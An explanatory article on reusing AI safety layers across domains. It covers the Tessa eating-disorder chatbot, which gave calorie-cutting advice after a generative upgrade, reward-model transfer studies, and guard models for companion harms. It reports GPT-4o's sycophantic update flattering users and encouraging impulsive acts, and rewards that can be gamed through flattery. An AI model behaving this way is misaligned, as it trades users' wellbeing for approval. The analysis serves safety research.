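# Reusing an AI safety architecture in a different domain: from narrow, rule-bound tasks to care, companionship and general assistance

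## What is a safety architecture, and what does validating one show?

A safety architecture is the set of layers that keep an AI product's behaviour acceptable: written policy, training, classifiers that screen messages, fallback actions, and escalation to people. Developers tune and test these layers for one domain, which is a setting with its own users, tasks, possible harms, length of interaction and available help. They often reuse the layers in another domain, for instance by moving safeguards from an assistant with a fixed list of tasks to one that offers care or companionship. The earlier test results may no longer apply after such a move. Those for Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, stopped applying even though the product kept its name, web page and purpose.

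### The Tessa case

The chatbot Tessa delivered Body Positive, a prevention programme for women at risk of an eating disorder. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) funded the work, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and elsewhere wrote the content, and a company then called X2AI, later Cass, supplied the software. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes an introduction and eight scripted conversations, on topics such as media images, exercise and bingeing, which the chatbot started in a fixed order. The researchers admitted women aged 18 to 30 who scored high on a questionnaire about weight and shape. They excluded women whose screening suggested an existing eating disorder and gave them referral information, including how to reach NEDA's helpline.

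*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 high-risk women to the chatbot Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months. Overall eating-disorder symptoms also fell further at three months, by 0.29 of a standard deviation, but the difference had gone by six months. The researchers found no effect on depression, anxiety or the internalised ideal of thinness. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with the chatbot at three months and 2.13 times as high at six. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist, told the medical news site MDedge that the comparison with a waiting list left it unclear how Tessa would fare against other interventions.

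All of that concerns benefit, whereas the case for Tessa's safety rested mostly on people having written every reply in advance. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," the lead developer, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The scripts still needed many corrections. Over six months the team reviewed 52,129 user comments and found that the scripts sometimes praised answers they shouldn't have. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the script praised the reply. The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks, which still didn't address the answer. X2AI's platform-wide crisis module reacted to keywords, and it interrupted a user who had written that negative conversations about her body were only "hurting myself". Chan and colleagues advised regular transcript review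 even for a finished programme, since any later change might introduce new faults.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* goes further and argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because a proprietary algorithm judged the tone of what users typed. Tessa's developers themselves called it a hybrid. But the algorithm only helped choose among prewritten replies, so Tessa could not say anything outside that fixed set.

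NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described it as an "enhanced question and answer feature". Tessa could now compose answers that nobody had written. In May 2023, many people tried the chatbot after news that NEDA was closing its human-staffed helpline. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant recovering from long-standing anorexia. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* recounts that Maxwell asked whether safe weight loss was possible "without engaging my eating disorder". Tessa answered yes and recommended eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than the body uses. NEDA took the chatbot offline on 30 May.

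Who knew about the change is still in dispute. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the organisation and that it would have refused. NEDA's first statement, to Cheddar News, blamed a hack, but Rauws's account of the upgrade soon replaced that explanation. WMAR 2 News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* reported that Fitzsimmons-Craft, who no longer worked on Tessa, had to infer from Maxwell's transcripts that someone had switched on "some ChatGPT-like functionality".

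There had been warnings. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots of Tessa steering a user away from "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said those lines were scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written them. Rauws also said that NEDA reported a bad generated answer in early 2023, but Thompson did not know what incident he meant. By NEDA's own account, it had seen a faulty answer but had not learned that a different kind of system was now producing answers. The company that changed the system was not the group that had run the trial, and no one seems to have been responsible for connecting the two groups.

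Cass found about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that holiday weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That is one in a thousand, but the total includes every message, and most gave the chatbot no occasion to recommend a diet. Neither Cass nor NEDA reported how often a person with an eating disorder who asked about losing weight received dieting advice, which would be a more useful figure. The weekend was also unusual, with traffic up 600% and many visitors deliberately testing the chatbot, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

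### The layers and the path of a message

Tessa's original architecture needed few safeguards because people could read every possible reply. Nobody can read every reply a large language model might produce, so developers divide the work of keeping it safe among several layers.

The policy is the written statement of what the product should and should not do. It usually contains or implies a harm taxonomy, which is the list of harm categories that a classifier or test covers. The other layers are meant to implement the policy, so a harm overlooked in the policy tends to be absent from all of them.

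A reward model gives answers numerical scores for quality. Developers collect comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers, and train the reward model to predict those choices. Its scores help to train another model or to select among that model's answers. Safety training changes the answering model itself, so that it tends to behave acceptably without an outside check. In a December 2025 post on how its Claude models handle talk of suicide, Anthropic described rewarding appropriate answers during training. It defined "appropriate" partly by people's preferences and partly by data expressing the company's own view of Claude's character. Anthropic also uses a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that the company can revise without retraining the model.

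Safety classifiers, also called guard models, are separate models that label users' messages, the system's replies, or both as safe or unsafe. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, propose a typical arrangement for an eating-disorder chatbot. A list of forbidden patterns, such as a number followed by "calories", catches the obvious cases. A classifier then gives each remaining message a risk score between 0 and 1. The system blocks messages that score above an upper threshold, allows those below a lower one, and sends those in between for review or asks the user to clarify. After the model drafts a reply, the system runs a second round of checks on the draft and withholds it if any check returns "unsafe" or "uncertain".

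The fallback is what the system does next, whether that is refusing, stopping, showing a helpline number or escalating to a person. On Claude.ai, a classifier that detects possible suicidal thoughts triggers a banner with crisis services. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a form of human escalation in which a small team reviews ChatGPT conversations where a user appears to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts or refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI later added a slower route for self-harm, which lets users name an adult as their Trusted Contact. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, trained reviewers look at the case before anyone alerts that person.

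Areias, Botelho and colleagues, most of them at the health company Sword Health, built an architecture that screens each user message before a language model answers it (*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, 2026). A small classifier receives the new message along with the whole conversation so far, and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. Safe messages go straight to the language model. A flagged message goes to a second, slower model, which checks whether the risk is real or whether the user was exaggerating, speaking in metaphor or describing the past. If the second model confirms the risk, the system adds a clinical protocol to the language model's instructions before the language model writes its reply. The protocol covers what to ask and which crisis services to offer.

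The researchers had simulated patients talk to two language models. Wherever the layer confirmed a risk, they generated a second continuation with the layer switched off. Five licensed psychologists, unaware that there were two versions, rated the results. With the layer on, the estimated chance of a proper escalation rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The size of the gain depended heavily on the underlying model, because the layer had much more to correct in Qwen3.5-27B than in GPT-5-chat.

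Reddy and Reddy trace Tessa's failure to missing layers of this kind, including input and output checks, a route to a human, control over changes, and a way to undo them. They treat Tessa as still scripted in 2023, but Cass's account contradicts this, and correcting it changes the explanation of the failure. In the scripted version, the fixed set of replies served as an output check, which the generative feature removed. According to Rauws, Cass limited the feature's data to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. These measures were much weaker safeguards than the fixed replies.

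### Validation as a claim with conditions

Validation provides evidence that a system meets a stated safety claim under stated conditions of use. People often shorten this to "the chatbot has been validated", which leaves out the conditions. For Tessa, the full claim would have been roughly that women aged 18 to 30, at raised risk of an eating disorder but without one, can work through eight scripted conversations over about a month without receiving harmful advice. The claim would also have required staff to review the transcripts, and a crisis module and a helpline to be available as backup.

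By the end of May 2023 hardly any of this still held. The replies were no longer all scripted, and visitors could ask whatever they liked, in any order. Maxwell belonged to the group that the researchers had screened out. (Whether NEDA offered Tessa to such people had been unclear from the start. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge before the launch that NEDA would offer it to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at risk, but the Journal reported that NEDA did not offer it to people deemed to have one.) NEDA was also closing the helpline to which the researchers had referred the women they excluded. Later events did not undermine the trial result, but it was about a different system and different people.

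Test conditions matter just as much when the system stays the same. Areias and colleagues measured their detection layer's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it does not flag). On single prompts written by people, sensitivity was 0.88 and specificity was 0.98. On whole simulated conversations, the figures were 0.92 and 0.85. When they tested whether the layer had flagged the particular messages that psychologists considered risky, sensitivity fell to 0.57 and specificity was 0.96.

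A buyer could honestly quote any of these numbers, but which one is relevant depends on the claim. For identifying risky conversations to review later, the relevant figure is 0.92. The last result matters more if the aim is to step in at the right moment, although part of the shortfall arises because it is hard to say exactly which message a risk begins with. In about a fifth of the unsafe conversations, the layer raised its first flag two or more user turns after the psychologists did.

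A validation result also depends on how a real case is defined. The researchers counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist thought it was. When they required a majority instead, the share of harm-to-others alarms that were correct dropped from 84% to 55%, with no change to the software. The patients were also simulated, so the claim does not yet extend to real patients.

### Rule-bound and open-ended domains

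In some domains, such conditions are fairly easy to state and keep to. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes Dynamic Response, a large-scale assistant that proposes actions to users from the set they are eligible for. Software checks eligibility before the model starts work and again while it calls tools. Final checks on the reply cover its format, its references, any risky phrasing and the identifiers of the actions it proposes. If something goes wrong, the assistant falls back to a cautious answer based on the information it already has. The fallback cannot invent an action, and it logs what triggered it so engineers can tell a technical fault from a case the policy did not cover.

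Most of those checks have a definite answer, because the user either is or is not eligible. Checks on emotional support rarely do. The psychologists who rated escalation for Areias and colleagues agreed only moderately on whether a reply had handled the risk properly (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A test in such a domain has the same uncertainty, however many conversations it includes.

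| | Rule-bound domain | Open-ended domain |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A known group, often screened or logged in | Anyone, including people the designers meant to exclude |
| Tasks | A closed list | Whatever the user brings up |
| Right answer | Checkable against a rule, record or script | Depends on the person and the moment; experts may disagree |
| Harms | Mostly known in advance | Partly unforeseen; some build up over weeks |
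| Session length | Short, with a clear end | Long or recurring, with no natural end |
| Fallback | Stopping usually costs the user little | Stopping may leave someone without help |
| Examples | Dynamic Response; Tessa as the researchers tested it | ChatGPT or Claude as emotional support; Tessa after the upgrade |

The two columns are the ends of a range, and a product can fall at different points on different rows. The scripted version of Tessa had a closed list of tasks but dealt with a sensitive subject, which is why its developers found harmful exchanges even though they had written its replies themselves.

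### Four kinds of shift

Moving from one domain to another causes distribution shift, any difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The term covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

- Different inputs: Tessa's scripts dealt with replies to its own prompts, while visitors in May 2023 arrived with questions of their own about losing weight.
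- Different prevalence, or how common real cases are in the traffic a classifier sees: psychologists found risk in 499 of the 662 conversations that Areias and colleagues had them label, and in the everyday traffic of a general assistant, where real cases are much rarer, a far larger share of the alarms would be false.
- A changed meaning of the right answer: losing one to two pounds a week is generally safe advice for people who need to lose weight for their health, and dangerous advice for someone with anorexia.
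- Harms missing from the taxonomy: OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and only with an October update, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), did it create a test set for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

New inputs and a new prevalence leave signs that an operator can look for, such as unfamiliar topics in the logs or a jump in the number of alarms. When the right answer changes, there may be no such signs, because the question and the reply can both look normal and only someone who knows the new users will see the harm. Cass's restriction to authoritative sources, for example, would probably have let Tessa's dieting tips through, because they resembled mainstream health guidance. A harm missing from the taxonomy is also hard to see, because the product's own tests have no category for it.

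A shift of any of these kinds is a reason to doubt the old evidence, though the system may still work well. Finding out requires revalidation, which means gathering new evidence for the safety claim after the conditions of use have changed. Thompson said in 2023 that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had revalidated all its content. Checking all the content is feasible for a script, which is finite, but not for a generative system, which produces its content only when someone asks a question. NEDA later said that Tessa would return only in its rule-based form. This would restore at least the most important of the old conditions and so make the old evidence relevant again.

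Other teams in the same field have gathered new evidence even for small changes in setting or users. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule-based chatbot in public use, which the team had already studied in a research setting. Washington University is adapting an existing prevention chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to the registry summary *Smartphone chatbot to prevent eating disorders in teens*, it plans to run a new trial with about 400 participants, again excluding anyone who already has an eating disorder.

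## Does a reward model still prefer the better answer in a new domain?

A reward model used on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on can produce ordinary-looking scores even when it ranks the answers badly. To test the ranking, someone has to collect answers from the new domain, decide which are better, and check whether the model scores those higher. Researchers have done this for several changes of domain. The results range from no better than chance, for reward models trained on maths and used on chat, to fairly good, for general reward models used on counselling.

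### How training sets the scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. The training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

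loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

over all the pairs. A tie costs 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13.

A reward model's training loss compares only answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 on an algebra question and a score of 3 on a question about grief may not indicate the same quality. A developer who blocks answers below a certain score therefore has to reset that threshold when moving to a new domain.

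A reward model's loss is computed only on its training pairs. If every pair is about algebra, the loss does not penalise the model for scoring a cruel reply to a grieving user above a kind one. Whether the model does so depends on how training on algebra incidentally changes its scores for other replies.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out this side effect. In the usual design, which they call an explicit reward model, a language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector h, and the score is the product of h with a vector of weights u. Suppose, for simplicity, that training changes only u. One training step on a pair then changes the score of any other answer by

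change in r(new) = η · g · h(new) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))

Here η is the step size and g is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong preference. Applying the formula to two new answers, a and b, and subtracting shows how the gap between them moves:

change in (r(a) − r(b)) = η · g · (h(a) − h(b)) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))

A training pair thus helps to rank a new pair only to the extent that the two pairs differ in the same direction. If sound and flawed proofs differ in ways unrelated to how tactful and tactless replies differ, the product is close to zero. Maths training then barely changes how the reward model ranks the replies, and with a new set of weights that ranking is arbitrary. The pairs may also share an irrelevant direction, such as length, in which case the maths data will teach the reward model to rank replies by length. As the model learns to rank the maths pairs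 correctly, g and the updates shrink towards zero, even if scores in other domains are still wrong.

### From maths to chat and back

Razin and colleagues then tested the move to a new domain in practice, this time letting training change the whole network. They built reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of preferences between solutions to maths problems, and others on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. They tested all of them on maths, chat and code, including parts of RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models.

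They also compared two designs. An implicit reward model bases its score on how much more probable an answer is under the trained language model than under the original one, and has no separate weights for scoring. The table gives pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Design and training data | Maths (RewardMATH) | Maths (RewardBench) | Chat (UltraFeedback) | Code (RewardBench) |
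|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, maths | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.487 | 0.604 |
| Explicit, chat | 0.594 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| Implicit, maths | 0.972 | 0.515 | 0.475 | 0.740 |
| Implicit, chat | 0.593 | 0.737 | 0.646 | 0.830 |

The explicit maths model scored 97% and 99% on two separate maths benchmarks, but these results would not have shown a team that it was useless for chat. It averaged 50.5% across chat and code together. A variant that asks the language model whether an answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, did a little better, falling from 98% on maths to 56% elsewhere.

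The results in the other direction are more mixed. The explicit chat model did poorly on maths but lost no accuracy on code. The implicit chat model did better on code and one of the maths sets than on chat, perhaps because those comparisons were easier. So accuracy in the original domain is a poor guide to accuracy in the new one, which can be higher or lower.

A move may also change the wording of answers without changing their substance. In a small test, the researchers trained reward models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes". They then replaced "yes" and "sure" with "certainly" and "absolutely", and reworded the rejected replies too. Explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly. Implicit ones got about 2% right, which means training had led them to prefer the wrong reply in almost every reworded pair. In ordinary chat, paraphrasing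 did much less damage, but both designs still lost six or seven points.

These reward models learned from one or two thousand pairs of a single kind, whereas developers of general reward models usually mix many kinds of data. The maths-to-chat result shows how little narrow training may carry over, but not how much worse a broad reward model would do in a new domain.

### When two datasets share a label

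People more often assume that a reward model trained for "helpfulness" will recognise helpfulness anywhere. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on six public datasets, three of preferences for helpful answers and three for harmless ones. They trained each reward model on only one dataset and tested it on the other two of the same type.

The researchers mainly studied weak supervision, in which a small language model labels the data and a larger one learns from those labels. Faulty labels explained only a small part of the failure to transfer. Even when trained on the original labels, the larger model scored an average of 5.2 percentage points lower on new datasets than a model trained on the dataset being tested. Using plain weak labels widened that gap by another 1.15 points.

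Accuracy varied widely around the average. A Llama model trained on the original labels of HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% on that dataset but 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, where a model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored 72.6%. Transfer between some harmlessness datasets worked much better. A model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, higher than the 89.3% of the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. In the opposite direction, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 81.2% on RAIL, compared with 91.1% for the model trained on RAIL. Successful transfer from one domain to another is therefore weak evidence that transfer will work in reverse.

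The datasets differ in more than their labels. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Human annotators chose the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. In all three helpfulness datasets the preferred answer is usually the longer one, but in all three harmlessness datasets it usually isn't. A reward model that learned from helpfulness data to favour longer answers would therefore be wrong more often than right on harmlessness data. Because the datasets differ in so many ways at once, the study cannot show which difference makes reward models less accurate on a new dataset.

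Le and colleagues also tried penalising the reward model when its internal representations drift too far from those of the original language model. This cut the average shortfall on new datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. It removed most of the extra loss due to weak labels, but barely reduced the loss that remains with the original labels.

### When users want different things

The right answer to a task can depend on who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,097 such tasks. For each task, language models wrote four answers in different styles, varying for instance in formality, detail and technicality, and four prompts, each of which made a different answer the right one. In one example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a user who wants precise legal wording, while a longer, chatty explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

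The researchers tested 24 reward-model configurations. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They also measured best-of-N accuracy, which is how often a reward model ranks the right answer above all the others. With four candidates, guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best result was 49.27%, from Qwen3-235B, which ranked all four answers at once.

Rewording the prompt changed some rankings. When Zhou and Li worded the same preference in three ways, the Skywork model gave the same full ranking each time in 58% of cases, and Qwen3-235B did so in only 16%. The two models were almost equally accurate, so comparing only their accuracy would miss this difference in reliability.

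The benchmark concerns style, and language models wrote both its prompts and its answers. It is also easier than companionship in one important respect, because every prompt makes the user's preference fairly clear. Someone who tells a companion about a bad day may not say whether they want advice or only a listener.

### Counselling

The test closest to the domains at issue here covers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on a client's thoughts and habits. For *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 118 counselling cases of six sessions each, some from textbooks and the American Psychological Association's website and others from a synthetic dataset. They turned these into almost 13,900 test items. Each item gives the reward model summaries of the earlier sessions and the current one, the latest exchanges, and possible replies from the counsellor.

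The right answer is always the counsellor's reply in the source case. For the wrong answers, the researchers told ten language models to write replies with a subtle fault, meant to be visible only to an expert. They took the faults from a review of what clients dislike about therapy, which lists 21 kinds of bad experience, such as being judged by the therapist, not being listened to, or losing hope. They also removed very long and very short replies so that a reward model could not succeed by judging length alone.

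To check the answer key, three licensed CBT practitioners each judged 200 of the pairs. Individually, they chose the intended reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of the pairs, and their majority choice matched it in 96%. All three made the same choice in 84%. This is high agreement for such a subjective field, although the deliberate faults in the wrong replies will have raised it.

The researchers tested 16 models, some purpose-built reward models and others general chatbots acting as judges. The one with the highest overall score, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, ranked 86.5% of pairs correctly, about as many as the practitioner who agreed least with the key. It ranked the counsellor's reply above four faulty ones in 67.0% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as a judge, did worse on pairs (78.0%) but best on the five-way choice (73.4%).

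Some drop is inevitable, since losing one of the four comparisons is enough to fail. If the comparisons were independent and each had the pairwise success rate, the top model would get all four right with probability 0.8646⁴, or 0.56. It scored 0.67, so its errors tend to occur together. One reason is that all four comparisons involve the same counsellor's reply. If that reply gets an unusually low score, it may lose to several other replies at once. The Skywork model in Zhou and Li's benchmark also scored higher than independence would predict, at 0.49 rather than 0.34. The mistakes are therefore concentrated in certain situations, and drafting more replies will not reliably help a client whose situation the reward model misjudges.

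No practitioner attempted the five-way choice, so there is no human figure to compare with the 67%. The three practitioners averaged 91% on pairs, which would imply 68% on the five-way choice if their errors were independent. Their errors would probably cluster too, which would raise that figure. The gap between the best reward models and clinicians may be smaller than the drop from 86.5% to 67.0% suggests.

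Reward models were better at spotting therapists who judged, belittled or ignored the client than at spotting replies designed to leave the client with more problems, less motivation or unpleasant feelings. On the second group, even strong models often scored below 65% on the five-way choice. These faults are particularly relevant to companionship because they lie in the effect on the client and may not show in any one sentence.

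Extra knowledge of the field helped a little. Zhou and colleagues gave three chatbot judges retrieved material on CBT, and all three improved, with GPT-4o mini rising from 62.7% to 65.8% on the five-way choice. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step lowered its score to 57.8%.

Language models wrote all of the benchmark's wrong answers, while human counsellors wrote at least some of the right ones, so a reward model might do well or badly because it generally favours one style of writing. The test also differs from real use, where most chatbot drafts would contain no deliberate fault and some might contain faults that nobody had thought to include in the test.

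### Can a general benchmark predict the result?

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether general benchmarks predict performance in counselling. If they do, a developer might not need to build a special one. They had four language models write 16 replies to each of a new set of counselling prompts and used each reward model to select the best. They then measured how closely the selected replies resembled a counsellor's own. The reward models' ranking on the counselling benchmark had a correlation of 0.700 with their ranking on this task, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their ranking on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 correlated almost as strongly, at 0.633.

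This is encouraging for reuse because it suggests that much of what makes a reward model good in general also matters in counselling. However, the evidence is thin. The reported correlations and significance levels are consistent with a comparison of only nine reward models, and with so few, a small change in their ranking would erase the difference between 0.700 and 0.633. BERTScore measures how closely texts resemble each other, which is weak evidence of whether a reply would help a client.

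Individual models can also be exceptions to a general ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came close to the top in Zhou and Li's pairwise test, with 68.0%, but ranked fourteenth of 16 in the counselling test, where it got the five-way choice right only 45.6% of the time. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 60.9%. A general benchmark may be enough to draw up a shortlist, but a developer would still need to test the particular reward model it intends to use.

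Even a test in the right domain may miss a weakness if it counts only right and wrong rankings. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose instead measuring the reward model's confidence, which is the Bradley-Terry probability it gives to the better answer. If that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy does not change, but another small disturbance could reverse the ranking. They call a reward model suitable for a given condition, such as prompts with typing errors, if that condition lowers its average confidence by no more than a margin chosen beforehand.

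Their method compares each test item with an altered copy of itself. This works for typing errors, new formats and translations, but not for a move from maths to counselling, because altering a maths problem can't produce a counselling session. A developer making that move needs new test items and people qualified to judge them.

### What happens when a system optimises the wrong reward

A reward model's errors matter more when its scores are used to select an answer than in accuracy tests, where someone else has already selected the answers to be scored. The highest-scoring answer is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high.

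Suppose a reward model's score for each answer is the sum of the answer's true quality and a random error unrelated to quality, both normally distributed. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the original domain. If the system drafts 16 answers and sends the one with the highest score, that answer will on average score 2.0 above the average draft and be 1.6 better in true quality. If the error's standard deviation rises to 2 in a new domain, the chosen answer will score 3.9 above the average draft but be only 0.8 better in quality. A developer who sees only the scores would see the gain double and miss that the real improvement had halved.

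Selection still helps in this example because the reward model's errors are random. If they consistently favour something harmful, such as flattery, the selected answer can be worse than one picked at random. Training against the reward goes further than selection because it changes which answers the model writes.

Le and colleagues observed a loss of this kind in a small test where reward models had to pick the best of four answers from UltraFeedback. With ordinary weak labels, the model trained on UltraFeedback succeeded 53.6% of the time, while the models trained on the other two helpfulness datasets succeeded 45.2% and 44.2% of the time. Those two still did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, so a reward model may remain somewhat useful outside the domain it was trained on.

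The best-known failure in a commercial product came from a reward that many companies would consider obviously sound. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

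According to that account, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Results looked good in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

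The rating measured whether users approved of an answer, and OpenAI used it as a sign of whether the answer was good for them. For many tasks approval is a reasonable sign, since a user whose code fails to run will probably not press thumbs-up. It is less reliable for personal advice, because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI noted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so users had partly moved the product into a new domain. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and its account did not include an experiment that removed only the new signal.

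### Rewards built for emotional support

One response is to design a reward for the new domain from the start. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese company Tencent, does this with simulated users. A language model plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. After each reply from the chatbot, the language model updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and gives reasons for the change. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

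This design avoids some of the problems described above because it judges whole conversations of up to ten turns and does not borrow preferences from another field. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the emotion score correlates strongly with a standard questionnaire on relationship quality. Training raised a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional-support benchmark, close to the best commercial models of mid-2025. The share of conversations that ended very badly fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's maths score barely changed.

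But the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing, so the chatbot may have learned partly what pleases DeepSeek-V3's version of a distressed person. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and harder to satisfy, the trained model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. That was still far above its score before training, so the training did carry over to a somewhat different user. The main results all come from simulated users and language-model judges, so they don't show how well the training carries over to people.

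The choice of reward is a deeper problem, because a simulated user's mood at the end of a chat is much closer to a thumbs-up than to a measure of wellbeing. The training instructions gave the chatbot the goal of improving its friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer. As training went on, the chatbot offered praise and deeper forms of empathy more often. Users will often need this, but a person with anorexia might feel better after a chatbot praised her for skipping lunch, and a lonely person might feel better each evening while growing more dependent on the chats. Both cases would score as successes if the reward depended only on the user's mood at the end.

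*PERM* (2026) describes another reward design for empathetic chatbots. The reward depends on how well the supporter understands and responds, how the person seeking support would receive the reply, and how the exchange would look to a bystander. This should make it harder for a chatbot to earn a high reward through flattery alone. In a blinded comparison, most participants preferred the resulting answers, but this is again evidence that people approve of the answers, not that the answers help them. To show that either reward serves users' interests, researchers would need something like the trial of the original Tessa, with real people, a comparison group and symptoms measured months later.

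## Does a safety classifier still recognise harm in a new domain?

Like a reward model, a safety classifier can fail in a new domain. Its taxonomy may lack a harm that occurs there, which calls for a new policy and new training. People may express a familiar harm in unfamiliar words, which calls for fresh examples of existing categories. Or its alarm threshold may suit a setting where real cases are more common, in which case adjusting the threshold may be enough. Researchers seldom isolate these causes, so a poor score often reflects more than one.

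### Harms missing from the taxonomy

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) sets out a taxonomy of companion harms based on 35,390 conversation excerpts. According to the paper, earlier taxonomies mostly concern generic, task-oriented AI. Much of what the new taxonomy adds is relational harm, or harm in how a companion treats its user over time.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested whether guard models recognise such harm. They used the taxonomy's 13 categories, four of which they count as relational:

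- Disregard: dismissing the user's feelings, needs or boundaries.
- Control: giving orders, making threats or restricting what the user does.
- Manipulation: influencing the user covertly, for instance through guilt or by withdrawing affection.
- Infidelity: behaving in a way the user could reasonably experience as cheating, such as professing love for someone else.

To create test material, the researchers had one language model play a user trying to draw out a particular harm, while another played the companion. A third, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the harm had occurred and in which reply. The researchers cut each conversation where it had occurred after the first harmful reply to make an unsafe example, and just before that reply to make a safe one. This produced 17,703 examples, of which they kept 857 for testing.

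They report results as F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of a classifier's alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A guard that never raises a false alarm but catches only one case in ten scores 18 out of 100. A guard scores zero on a category if it correctly identifies none of its cases. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all categories (here the 13 harms plus "safe"), so a rare harm counts as much as a common one.

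| Model | Disregard | Control | Manipulation | Infidelity | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0 | 22.9 | 0 | 11.5 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.9 | 63.9 | 36.0 | 80.8 | 55.9 |
| CompanionGuard | 24.0 | 78.1 | 46.2 | 76.4 | 68.3 |

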